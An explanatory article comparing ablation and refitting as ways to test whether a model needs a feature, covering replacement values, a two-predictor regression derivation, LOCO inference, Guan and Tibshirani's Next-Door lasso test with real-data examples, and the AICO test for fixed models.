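# Testing whether a neural network can do without a feature: ablation, refitting and leave-one-covariate-out inference

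## Two ways to ask whether a model needs a feature

A feature is a piece of information that a model uses to make predictions. It may be an input, such as a patient's age in a table of medical records, or something the model computes from its inputs. Researchers commonly test whether a model needs a feature in one of two ways. They can disable the feature in the trained model, change nothing else, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Or they can remove the feature and refit the model, so that the new fit can use the remaining features to compensate.

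The two procedures can give very different results. Suppose a researcher disables one feature of a neural network and the error doubles. The network as it stands depends on that feature, but the task may not, because a network trained without the feature might learn another way to predict just as well.

Both outcomes occur in practice. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, sorted the weights of image classifiers (the numbers that training adjusts) by size, set one band of them at a time to zero, and retrained the rest. When they removed the largest 10 percent, accuracy stayed 10 to 20 percent below its original level even after retraining. When they divided that tenth more finely, they found that the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1 percent. For the other bands of large weights,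 retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The experiment tested weights, though, and a single weight is smaller than what most researchers mean by a feature.

An induction head is a component of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and raises the probability of whatever followed it. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a 2026 study of small language models, disabling the strongest induction head lowered a score for completing copied sequences in three models by more than disabling random heads did. In the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) instead trained a billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy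 at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than that of an ordinarily trained model. Yet on 34 tasks whose answers the model cannot copy, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after a few examples of countries and capitals, it averaged 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for the ordinary model.

These results are compatible, since copying and recalling a capital are different abilities, and Şahin and colleagues weakened the heads without deleting them. But earlier researchers had suspected that the appearance of induction heads enabled models to learn from examples in general, and disabling a head in a finished model could not have shown whether they were right.

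### Features, loss and refitting

An input feature is a variable given to the model, such as a table column, a pixel or a token. An internal feature is something the network computes, such as the output of a single unit, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) or a block of layers, or a direction in the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it produces).

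A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared-error loss, a model that predicts 7 when the truth is 10 has a loss of 9. Ablation means disabling a feature in a trained network and evaluating the network again with its weights unchanged. The resulting rise in loss is the ablation cost. Refitting means fitting all or part of the model again with the feature unavailable. For example, a researcher might delete the age column and train a new model on the remaining columns. The refitting cost is the refitted model's loss minus the loss of the original model, also called the base model.

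Researchers use "ablation" for both procedures. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) uses it for retraining without a feature, and contrasts this with methods that identify which features an existing model relies on. Interpretability researchers mostly use it for the procedure without retraining. The difference is easy to miss in a summary of results, but the choice of procedure can change the conclusion, as *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

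Refitting is well defined when the fitting problem is convex, which means that every local minimum of the loss is a global one. Linear regression with squared-error loss is convex, so an optimiser that moves downhill reaches the same lowest loss from any starting point. Training a neural network is not convex in general, and two runs can end at different weights with different losses. Part of this variation comes from the seed, the number that determines a run's random initial weights and the order of its data. Şahin and colleagues used seed 1234 for their main models and seeds 1337 and 2807 for additional runs. A change in loss computed from one refitted network therefore reflects both the missing feature and random variation between runs. In *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) recommend several refits whenever the learning procedure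 has a random element.

### What to put in the feature's place

Ablation avoids the random variation of a second training run, but the researcher has to choose a value to replace the feature, because the network's later computations still need one. Suppose a hospital's model uses each patient's age, and the average age is 50. Zero ablation sets every age to 0, as if all the patients were newborns. Mean ablation sets every age to 50. Resample ablation gives each patient the age of another patient picked at random, and permutation does much the same by shuffling the whole age column.

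Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that setting an internal feature to zero is an arbitrary choice, since zero may not be a neutral value for it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm that replacing a feature's value can do. It deletes information about the current input, which is the harm the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the feature with the constant that gives the lowest loss.

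How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on what the measurement is for. Li and Janson compared replacement values for the attention heads and blocks of GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives an object. For the median component, the apparent importance under the optimal constant was 11.1 percent of that under zero ablation and 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement. Li and Subramani disabled whole groups of components in five language models and found that the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. The drops could correlate this highly and still differ greatly in size, so the result supports using either method to compare groups, but not treating the drop as an absolute amount.

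Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the same problem as one of calibration. They measure an intervention's dose on a scale where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal of the opposite answer. The doses given by zero and mean ablation vary from prompt to prompt. Dose is also relevant to self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation's effect within the same run of the network.

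For input features, the best-known hazard is extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the model's response to them reveals little about how it handles real patients. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also argue that this problem makes importance measures based on unrestricted shuffling flawed.

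Even a careful choice of replacement value does not make ablation and refitting agree, as the simplest regression with two related predictors shows.

### Two correlated predictors

Let an outcome Y depend on two predictors:

Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + noise

Both predictors have mean zero and variance s², and their correlation is r. The noise is independent of both and has variance v. With enough data, least-squares regression recovers the coefficients b₁ and b₂. The only error left is the noise, so the base model's expected squared error is v.

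Now ablate X₁ by replacing it with its mean, which is zero. The model predicts b₂X₂, and its error is b₁X₁ + noise. The expected square of that error is b₁²s² + v, so

ablation cost = b₁²s².

The correlation r does not appear. The ablation cost is the same whether X₂ is unrelated to X₁ or nearly a copy of it.

To refit without X₁, split X₁ into the part that X₂ predicts and a remainder:

X₁ = rX₂ + U

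The remainder U is uncorrelated with X₂. Since rX₂ has variance r²s², U has variance (1 − r²)s². Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Y = (b₂ + rb₁)X₂ + b₁U + noise.

Neither U nor the noise is correlated with X₂, so the best coefficient for X₂ on its own is b₂ + rb₁. The refitted model's expected squared error is b₁²(1 − r²)s² + v, and therefore

refitting cost = b₁²(1 − r²)s².

With b₁ = b₂ = s = 1, the numbers are as follows.

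| Correlation r | Ablation cost | Refitting cost | Coefficient of X₂ after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.0975 | 1.95 |

Ablating X₁ raises the mean squared error by r²b₁²s² more than removing X₁ and refitting does. Refitting raises the coefficient of X₂ by rb₁, and the difference in error is the variance of the added term, rb₁X₂. This term is the part of X₁'s contribution that X₂ can replace once its coefficient may change. Ablation keeps the coefficient at b₂, so none of X₁'s contribution is replaced. Neither increase in error depends on b₂, so even when b₂ = 0 and the base model does not use X₂, X₂ can replace most of X₁'s contribution after refitting if the correlation is high.

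Other replacement values do not bring ablation closer to refitting. If X₁ had a mean of m instead of zero, zero ablation would raise the loss by b₁²(s² + m²). Permutation raises it by 2b₁²s², twice as much as using the mean, which agrees with a theorem that Hooker and Mentch prove for least-squares regression. The mean is the best constant here, so it is also the optimal ablation in Li and Janson's sense, but at r = 0.9 it still raises the loss more than five times as much as refitting without X₁ does. Extrapolation does not explain the gap, because the model is linear and correct everywhere.

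The gap closes if the researcher replaces X₁ with rX₂, the best guess of X₁ from X₂. The old model's prediction then becomes (b₂ + rb₁)X₂, which is exactly the refitted model's prediction. But rX₂ depends on the current input, so this replacement does not remove what the input reveals about X₁. It uses the correlation between X₁ and X₂ to make the same adjustment that refitting makes by changing the coefficient on X₂.

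Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* the general version for linear models with any number of predictors. Ablating a predictor raises the mean squared error by its squared coefficient times its variance. Removing it and refitting raises the error by the squared coefficient times only the part of that variance that the other predictors cannot account for linearly. The two increases therefore differ by the squared coefficient times the part that the others can account for. They are equal when the predictor is uncorrelated with all the others. If the others reproduce it almost perfectly, removing it and refitting barely raises the error, even when its coefficient is large.

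Mean ablation can rank features differently from refitting, as well as inflate their importance. In one simulation by Gao and colleagues, the outcome is 1.5X₁ + 1.2X₂ + X₃ plus noise, where each predictor has variance 1 and only X₁ and X₂ are correlated. By the formulas above, mean ablation of X₁, X₂ and X₃ raises the mean squared error by 2.25, 1.44 and 1 respectively, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, refitting without each predictor raises it by about 0.43, 0.27 and 1, so X₃ ranks first instead of last.

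Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network that predicts winter precipitation in the southwestern United States from ten indices of ocean temperature. Several of the indices for the El Niño region nearly duplicate one another. Replacing an index with its mean greatly overstated the importance of Niño 3 and Niño 3.4, compared with retraining the network without that index.

In linear regression, refitting without a feature can never raise the loss on the fitting data more than mean ablation does, because the ablated model is one of the models the refit can produce. For a network, this holds only for the best possible refit. An actual training run may stop at a worse solution than the ablated network, in which case part of the measured increase in loss comes from poor optimisation.

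### Three views of what to test

Li and Janson motivate ablation by asking for the best performance the model could have achieved without the component, but they require every other part of the model to stay fixed. Without that requirement, answering the same question means refitting the model. The right version depends on what the answer is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed model uses a patient's sex is asking about the weights in use. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a certain biomarker is strictly necessary for the best predictions. Testing one set of weights would not answer her question.

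Researchers accordingly differ over what it means for a feature to be indispensable, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, have a name for the quantity that matters on each of three views:

- **Model reliance.** The thing to test is the trained network itself, because the question is what these particular weights use.
- **Algorithm reliance.** The thing to test is what refitting can achieve without the feature, as in leave-one-covariate-out inference (LOCO) and the Next-Door test for the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
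- **Model class reliance.** The thing to test is the whole set of models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model, and a feature is indispensable only if all of them rely on it.

In the two-predictor example with r = 0.9, removing X₁ raises the loss by 1 if the trained model is left as it is, but by only 0.19 if the model is refitted. Whether every good linear model needs X₁ depends on how much extra loss a good model may have. Some good models do without X₁ if the limit is 0.2, but they all need it if the limit is 0.1.

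## The refitting view: LOCO and the Next-Door test for the lasso

On the refitting view, a variable's importance is how much worse prediction gets when the variable is unavailable and the rest of the model can adjust. This view is most compelling when someone must decide whether to collect the variable, as the doctor must with the biomarker. If she stops measuring it, she can fit a new model to the remaining variables instead of keeping the old one with a column left blank.

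A rise in prediction error also means the same thing whether or not the model is correct. A regression coefficient is easy to interpret if the true relationship is linear, but much harder if it is not. Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2018), in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, suggest that statisticians focus on coefficients mainly because they are used to assuming a correct linear model.

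Coefficients can also mislead when several models predict equally well. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (Pantazis, Lagani and colleagues, 2018) describes an analysis of breast cancer data in which different training/test splits of the same dataset led to different sets of genes, all about equally predictive. Someone who saw only one set might conclude that its genes were necessary.

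### Leave-one-covariate-out inference

"Covariate" is another word for a predictor. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO, which works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Fit a model f to the first half, using all the predictors.
3. Delete predictor j from the first half and run the same fitting procedure again, to get a model f₋ⱼ.
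4. For each case in the second half, with predictors x and outcome y, compute the excess error

Δⱼ = |y − f₋ⱼ(x)| − |y − f(x)|.

If the base model predicts 7 and the refitted model predicts 5 for a true outcome of 10, their errors are 3 and 5, so the excess error is 5 − 3 = 2. A positive value means the refitted model did worse on that case.

Neither model has used the second half, so the excess errors there are independent draws from a single distribution. Testing whether the variable matters then reduces to testing whether their mean or median is above zero. For the mean, the researcher divides the average excess error by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis of no importance if the ratio is large. This test relies on an approximation that improves with sample size. For the median, the sign test counts how many of the excess errors are positive. If the true median is zero, each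 one is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test is valid at any sample size and assumes almost nothing about the distribution. A researcher who tests several variables should divide the significance level by the number of variables tested.

Lei and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 predictors, only five of which affected the outcome. They fitted the lasso to half the cases, and it selected 17 predictors, including all five relevant ones. When they refitted the lasso without each of the 17 in turn, the confidence intervals for the median excess error lay well above zero for the five relevant predictors and close to zero for the other 12.

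They also developed a version for individual cases. It starts with an interval that contains a new case's outcome with, say, 90 percent probability, then finds the range of excess errors that outcomes in that interval would produce. In a simulation with six predictors, many of the intervals for the three that mattered lay entirely above zero, at values where the predictor had a large effect. The intervals for the other three all contained zero. A variable can matter for some cases and not others, which a single average would hide.

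LOCO works with any fitting procedure, including a neural network, but its results depend on the procedure. In his talk *LOCO*, Ryan Tibshirani (2018) applied several procedures to simulated data much like those above. With a sparse additive model, which allows each predictor a curved effect, he tested eight predictors, including all five relevant ones. With a random forest he tested 20, including only three of the relevant ones. The results also depend on how much of the data is used for training. Tibshirani suggested using cross-validation to choose among several procedures and treating the whole process, including that choice, as the procedure under test.

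Another drawback of the split is that each model learns from only half of the data. A recent method called LOCO-MP avoids the split by training many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and predictors. As *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) explains, averaging the small models that never used predictor j gives a model without j, with no further fitting. Each case can likewise serve as a test case for the small models that did not train on it. However, the result measures a variable's importance to that ensemble, so it does not help someone who wants to use a different kind of model.

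### One fitted model or the whole procedure

LOCO fits both models on the same training half. A different training half would give different models and might give the variable a different importance, so LOCO measures importance conditional on one set of training data. A marginal measure would average over all the training sets the researcher might have drawn.

Guan and Robert Tibshirani (2018), in *Post model-fitting exploration via a "Next-Door" analysis*, argue that the right choice depends on how people will use the model. If a hospital fits a model once and then uses it for years, the conditional measure is appropriate, because the training data will not change. If the hospital repeats the whole procedure whenever new data arrive, including the choice of settings such as the lasso's penalty, it should prefer a measure that averages over the randomness in the whole procedure. They also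 describe an intermediate method, by Markovic, Xia and Taylor, that holds the chosen penalty and the selected variables fixed and averages over the rest.

The marginal measure is much harder to estimate, since the researcher has only one dataset. Splitting it repeatedly does not solve the problem, because each split gives an interval for a different quantity and, as Ryan Tibshirani pointed out, it is not clear how to combine them. He described inference on the marginal measure without assumptions about the data as an open problem. Evaluating one fitted model is easy with enough held-out data, but Luo and Barber (2024) later proved in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that it is hard to evaluate an algorithm's average performance over training sets of a given size when data are limited. Assuming that the algorithm is stable does not remove the difficulty, unless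 it is so stable that the fitted model is essentially nonrandom.

A researcher may want to know how much a variable could contribute to the best possible prediction, regardless of the algorithm used. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) separates this population importance from the variable's importance to a given learning procedure. Under squared-error loss, population importance is the average squared difference between the best predictions with and without the variable. In the earlier example of two correlated predictors, it equals the increase in error after refitting without the variable, provided that the best predictions are linear. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that LOCO converges to population importance if both fitted models converge to the best possible prediction functions.

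With limited data, they will not have converged. A calculation in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) splits the refitted model's squared error into the noise, the variable's true importance, and the refitted model's distance from the best prediction available without the variable. The base model's squared error consists of the noise and its own distance from the best prediction. Subtracting one from the other gives

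expected LOCO result = true importance + refitted model's estimation error − base model's estimation error.

A bad refit therefore makes a variable look more important than it is, and a bad base model makes it look less important. The two estimation errors cancel only if they are equal.

### The Next-Door test, step by step

Guan and Tibshirani wanted a test for the case where the user will repeat the whole procedure, and they wanted it to work without a separate held-out dataset. They focused on the lasso, which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

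(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where n is the number of cases. The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second penalises large coefficients. A larger penalty λ sets more coefficients to exactly zero. The predictors with nonzero coefficients are the ones that the lasso has selected.

With ordinary least squares and plenty of data, it makes no difference whether a researcher tests a predictor's coefficient or tests whether deleting the predictor and refitting makes prediction worse. With the lasso, it does. Most methods for inference after selection test whether a coefficient in the selected model is zero. Guan and Tibshirani test the effect of deletion, in three steps:

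1. Choose λ by cross-validation and fit the lasso. This gives the base model.
2. For each selected predictor j, fix its coefficient at zero and refit at the same λ. The refit may use all the remaining predictors, including those that the base model left out. This gives the nearby model for j.
3. Test whether the nearby model has a higher prediction error than the base model.

Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, or folds. It fits the model to all the folds but one, measures the error on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set once. Let Err be the base procedure's expected test error, averaged over training data and over the choice of λ, and let Errⱼ be the same quantity when predictor j is unavailable. The hypotheses are

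H₀: Errⱼ ≤ Err  against  H₁: Errⱼ > Err.

The null hypothesis is that prediction without j is at least as good as prediction with it. If the test rejects the null, the predictor is indispensable. If not, Guan and Tibshirani call the nearby model an acceptable alternative to the base model. The null given here follows their formal statement of the test, because their introduction misprints it with the inequality reversed.

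#### Two selection effects

It would be simplest to compare the two cross-validation errors directly, but the data have already influenced the comparison in two ways.

The first influence is the choice of λ. Suppose a researcher tries 50 penalties and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validation error. That error is probably lowest partly by chance, so it underestimates the true error. The nearby model uses the same penalty, but the researcher did not choose it to minimise that model's error, so chance lowers that model's measured error by less. The gap between the models can then look larger than it is.

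The second influence is the choice of hypothesis. The researcher tests only the predictors that the lasso selected because they looked useful in these data. Guan and Tibshirani expect this effect to be small when the number of predictors is moderately large, because selecting j should have little influence on the error of a model that excludes j. They correct for the two effects separately.

#### Removing the bias with noise

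To correct for the choice of λ, Guan and Tibshirani make two noisy copies of the cross-validation errors. They use one copy to choose the penalty and the other to measure the error. Let Q be the list of cross-validation errors for all the penalties, with and without predictor j. Draw random noise Z that has the same covariance as the sampling error in Q, and form

Q₁ = Q + √α Z  and  Q₂ = Q − Z/√α.

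The covariance between Q₁ and Q₂ is the covariance of Q minus the covariance of Z, because √α times 1/√α is 1. These two covariances are equal, so Q₁ and Q₂ have zero covariance. In large samples the errors are approximately normal, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. Random error that makes a penalty look good in Q₁ therefore does not carry over to Q₂.

By default α is 0.1. The noise in Q₁ then has a tenth of the variance of the sampling error, so the chosen penalty is usually sensible. The noise in Q₂ has ten times the variance of the sampling error, which would make a single measurement useless. Guan and Tibshirani therefore draw the noise 1,000 times, choose a penalty each time, and average the errors from Q₂. The full method also adds a little more noise to both copies to avoid technical problems when some of the errors are almost perfectly correlated.

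#### The p-value and the model score

The p-value comes from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between samples by resampling the data at hand. Each case's loss has already been recorded under every penalty, with and without predictor j. The bootstrap resamples cases from this record with replacement, 10,000 times by default, and repeats the de-biasing each time without refitting the lasso. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the de-biased difference exceeds its expected value by at least as much as the observed difference exceeds zero. As small corrections, Guan and Tibshirani add noise in case the difference barely varies between resamples, and shrink the spread of errors across penalties, which sampling noise makes too wide.

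The model score corrects for the choice of hypothesis by dividing the p-value by the selection frequency, which is the proportion of resampled datasets in which the lasso selects the predictor. If a predictor has a p-value of 0.29 and the lasso selects it 78 percent of the time, its score is 0.29/0.78 = 0.37. The score can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

Dividing the p-value by the selection frequency keeps the false rejection rate among selected predictors within 10 percent when the cutoff is 0.1. Suppose the lasso selects a dispensable predictor in a fraction γ of samples. Its score is below 0.1 only if its p-value is below 0.1γ, which happens in at most a fraction 0.1γ of all samples. Even if the lasso selected the predictor in all of those samples, they would make up at most 0.1γ/γ, or 10 percent, of the samples where it is selected. Guan and Tibshirani recommend the score when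 a false rejection would have serious consequences. Otherwise they prefer the p-value, which detects weak effects more often.

### What the test finds in real data

Guan and Tibshirani's first example uses data on men who had surgery for prostate cancer, with 67 training cases, 30 test cases and eight predictors. The outcome is the logarithm of the patient's level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. The lasso selected seven of the predictors. In the following table, the coefficient p-value comes from a test of whether the predictor's coefficient in the selected model is zero, and the deletion p-value from the Next-Door test.

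| Deleted predictor | Test error after refitting | Coefficient p-value | Deletion p-value | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.51 | | | |
| lcavol | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| lweight | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| svi | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| lcp | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| lbph | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| pgg45 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| age | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

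Only lcavol, the logarithm of the tumour's volume, is indispensable. Refitting without it raised the coefficient of svi from 0.25 to 0.46 and added the one predictor the base model had left out, but the error still rose from 0.51 to 0.87.

The coefficient of lweight, the logarithm of the prostate's weight, is clearly different from zero, with a p-value of 0.01. Yet its deletion p-value is 0.21. In the model refitted without lweight, the coefficient of lbph, a measure of benign enlargement of the prostate, rises from 0.18 to 0.29, and that of lcavol from 0.64 to 0.69. The test error is slightly lower than with lweight included.

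A p-value of 0.21 does not prove that lweight is dispensable. Deleting it raised the cross-validation error from 0.61 to 0.65, and that rise might be significant in a study with more than 67 patients. The test treats every predictor as dispensable unless the data provide enough evidence otherwise, so a small dataset will produce many "acceptable" models.

In large datasets the opposite problem can arise, because a very small increase in error can be significant. The second example uses 240 possible mutation sites in 1,073 samples of HIV to predict a measurement for the drug 3TC. The lasso selected 21 sites, of which sites 184, 65, 215 and 69 were indispensable at a cut-off of 0.1. Deleting site 184 raised the test error from 0.063 to 0.872, even though the refit doubled the coefficient of site 215 and raised that of site 41 from 0.007 to 0.186. Deleting site 69 raised the test error only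 to 0.064, so it matters little for prediction even though it counts as indispensable. Here too, some sites had small coefficient p-values but larger deletion p-values, such as 0.011 and 0.231 for site 54.

The third example, on gastric cancer, shows how much the choice of test cases matters. The data are measurements of 2,200 proteins at 12,480 pixels from 14 patients. A classification version of the lasso selected 19 proteins. Guan and Tibshirani list 15 of them, all with coefficient p-values of 0.005 or less, but only six of these had deletion p-values below 0.1. Deleting the protein with the largest coefficient raised the cross-validation error from 0.862 to 0.910 but lowered the error on five new patients from 0.501 to 0.480. Guan and Tibshirani attribute the mismatch to differences between patients, and having thousands of pixels does not make up for having so few patients.

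In all three datasets, they also ranked the selected predictors by p-value and added them one at a time to an ordinary regression. Using the deletion p-values to decide when to stop gave models with few predictors and nearly the lowest test error of any ranking.

### Redundant predictors

Nobody can measure how often the test is wrong on real data, because nobody knows which predictors are indispensable. Guan and Tibshirani therefore simulated data with 100 cases and ten predictors. The first five affect the outcome. Each of the other five is a near-copy of one of them, equal to 0.95 times the original plus 0.05 times random noise. A model can do without any of the copies because it has the originals, so a test with a target error rate of 0.1 should declare a copy indispensable at most 10 percent of the time.

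| Method | False rejection rate (target 0.10) |
|---|---|
| Coefficient test after selection | 0.54 |
| Deletion test with no correction for selection | 0.30 |
| Next-Door p-value | 0.10 |
| Next-Door model score | 0.09 |

The difference between 0.30 and 0.10 shows that the correction for selection matters. In a harder simulation, with 400 predictors of which 30 affected the outcome, the error rate was 0.51 for the uncorrected test, 0.13 for the Next-Door p-value and 0.11 for the score. The last two results are encouraging because the simulation had four times as many predictors as cases, while the theory behind the test assumes that the number of predictors stays fixed as the sample grows.

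If the lasso selects a copy instead of its original, the copy's coefficient in the selected model is nonzero, and a coefficient test that detects this is correct. Such rejections are included in the figure of 0.54, but they are false only as answers to the question of whether prediction needs the copy. The simulation shows that whether a coefficient is nonzero and whether prediction needs the predictor are questions with different answers when predictors are redundant, not that coefficient tests fail at their own task.

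Cao, Gregory and Wang (2020), in *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path*, also refit the lasso without a predictor, but they measure how much removing it changes the coefficients, rather than the predictions, over the whole range of penalties. They use the result to test whether the predictor's coefficient is zero. Deleting one of two nearly identical predictors can change the other's coefficient a great deal while hardly affecting prediction, so a variable could be important on their measure and dispensable on Guan and Tibshirani's.

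The refitting view also handles redundant variables poorly. If two variables are perfectly correlated, deleting either one doesn't make predictions worse, so both have zero importance even if they are highly predictive. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) makes this point about variables that predict how well a treatment works. Zero importance therefore doesn't mean that both can be dropped, since that would lose everything they contribute.

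One remedy is to delete variables in groups, which the software described by Burk and colleagues supports. Guan and Tibshirani's test also works for a set of predictors the user specifies, but they note that trying every combination is usually impractical. The 21 sites in the HIV model, for example, form 210 pairs and 1,330 triples. Burk and colleagues also describe the reverse procedure, which compares a model with only one variable to a model with none. Two identical variables would then both score highly, but so would a variable that duplicates information the researcher already has.

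### An exact sense of "dispensable"

Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, had earlier used the words "dispensable" and "indispensable" in a different sense. The lasso can have several solutions, which are different sets of coefficients that all minimize its objective. He called a variable dispensable if its coefficient is zero in at least one solution, and indispensable if it is nonzero in all of them. This definition doesn't use a statistical test or measure how much worse the model does when a variable is deleted. All the solutions have the same fitted values and the same sum of absolute coefficients, so leaving out a dispensable variable doesn't worsen the fit to the data used for fitting.

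He gave an example with five cases, ten variables and λ = 1, in which the fourth variable is the average of the second and third: X₄ = (X₂ + X₃)/2. The lasso always sets variables 5 to 10 to zero. The solutions for the first four lie on a line between these two ends:

| Variable | Coefficient at one end | Coefficient at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | −0.8928 | −0.8928 |
| X₂ | 0.8687 | 0.2455 |
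| X₃ | 0.6232 | 0 |
| X₄ | 0 | 1.2465 |

Moving from the first end towards the second subtracts the same amount t from the coefficients of X₂ and X₃ and adds 2t to the coefficient of X₄. Because X₂ + X₃ = 2X₄, the predictions do not change. The sum of the absolute coefficients does not change either, as long as none of the three becomes negative. The movement has to stop at t = 0.6232, where the coefficient of X₃ reaches zero, because a larger t would make that coefficient negative and increase the penalty.

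X₃ and X₄ are both dispensable because X₃'s coefficient is zero at one end and X₄'s is zero at the other, but no solution leaves out both. Like deleting one variable at a time, the definition therefore doesn't show which dispensable variables can be left out together. X₂ is indispensable, even though the others determine it exactly (X₂ = 2X₄ − X₃), because a model without it could make the same predictions only with a larger sum of absolute coefficients.

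The two senses can disagree about the same variable. If the predictors have continuous distributions, the lasso has exactly one solution with probability one, and every selected variable is then indispensable in Ryan Tibshirani's sense. The same is true when there are more cases than predictors and no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. Under that condition, lweight in the prostate data is indispensable in his sense, although the Next-Door test finds no significant loss from deleting it.

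Pantazis and colleagues connect the two senses by relaxing the exact one. They note that exact ties are rare in real datasets, and they count two solutions as equivalent if the error of one is within a chosen percentage of the other's. They extend the labels "dispensable" and "indispensable" to this larger set of solutions. Their alternatives can use only variables that the original lasso solution selected, whereas a nearby model in the Next-Door test can bring in new ones. They also compare errors on the fitting data, so the user chooses the tolerance, and no statistical test justifies it.

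### What the convex penalised problem supplies

The Next-Door test relies on several properties of the lasso that a researcher could easily take for granted.

The lasso problem is convex, so the base model and the nearby model are the best solutions to their respective problems. An optimiser stopping at a poor local minimum can't make either model look worse.

The solution is also usually unique. Ryan Tibshirani shows that even when it is not, all solutions have the same fitted values, and no variable has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. So we can speak of *the* model without variable j. The test's theory makes the stronger assumption that the coefficients converge quickly to fixed values as the sample grows, both with and without the variable. This makes the fitted model nearly nonrandom in large samples, which lets Guan and Tibshirani draw some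 conclusions about the marginal measure despite the difficulty that Luo and Barber identified.

Guan and Tibshirani keep the penalty λ at the same value in the refit to "loosely control" the model's complexity, so that a change in error mostly reflects the missing variable and not a more or less flexible model. One could also choose λ again for each deletion, and Rinaldo and colleagues rerun both selection and fitting after removing a variable. Guan and Tibshirani consider this unnecessary for their test, which already averages over the choice of penalty.

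The lasso needs no refit for variables it did not select. Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test*, prove that, at a fixed penalty and under mild conditions, deleting a variable whose coefficient is already zero leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Deleting a variable is equivalent to forcing its coefficient to be zero. The original solution already meets that constraint and is the best of all possible solutions, so it is also the best of those that meet the constraint. If the penalty comes from cross-validation, deleting the variable could change the chosen penalty, but Katsevich and Ramdas argue that a suitable rule for choosing it preserves the result for most variables. With the penalty fixed, covering all 240 sites in the HIV data takes 21 refits on the full data.

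## The view that the trained network itself should be tested

A computer can refit a lasso 21 times quickly, but refitting a large network even once may take too much computation. The best reason to leave the weights alone, though, is that refitting produces a different network. If a lender's model uses applicants' sex, that remains true even if another model could predict defaults equally well without it.

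Ablating a feature can also increase the error much more than refitting without it. Suppose a factory's control system reads two nearly identical sensors and relies mostly on the first. Refitting without the first sensor would barely increase the error, because a new model could learn to use the second. But if the first sensor fails while the factory is still running the old model, ablation is a better guide to the damage.

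A claim about an internal feature describes how one trained network produces its output. Researchers say, for example, that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy a name into the answer. A network retrained without those heads might copy names with other heads, or it might fail, and neither result would show whether the claim about the original network was right. Li and Janson therefore hold the rest of the model fixed.

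A fixed network also makes the statistics easier, since there is no second training run to add random variation.

### AICO: a significance test without retraining

In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) present a test of whether an input feature improves the predictions of a fixed model. It works for any kind of model:

1. Train a model f on part of the data and set the rest aside.
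2. Choose a replacement value for the feature. For a continuous feature, this is the mean in the training data. For a categorical feature, it is the most common value other than the one the case actually has, so "yes" becomes "no".
3. For each held-out case, compute the feature effect

Δ = loss with the replacement value − loss with the true value.

4. Count the cases in which Δ is positive.

The null hypothesis is that the median of Δ is zero or less, meaning that replacing the feature worsens this model's predictions in at most half of cases. If the median is exactly zero, the number of cases where predictions get worse behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, as in LOCO's sign test.

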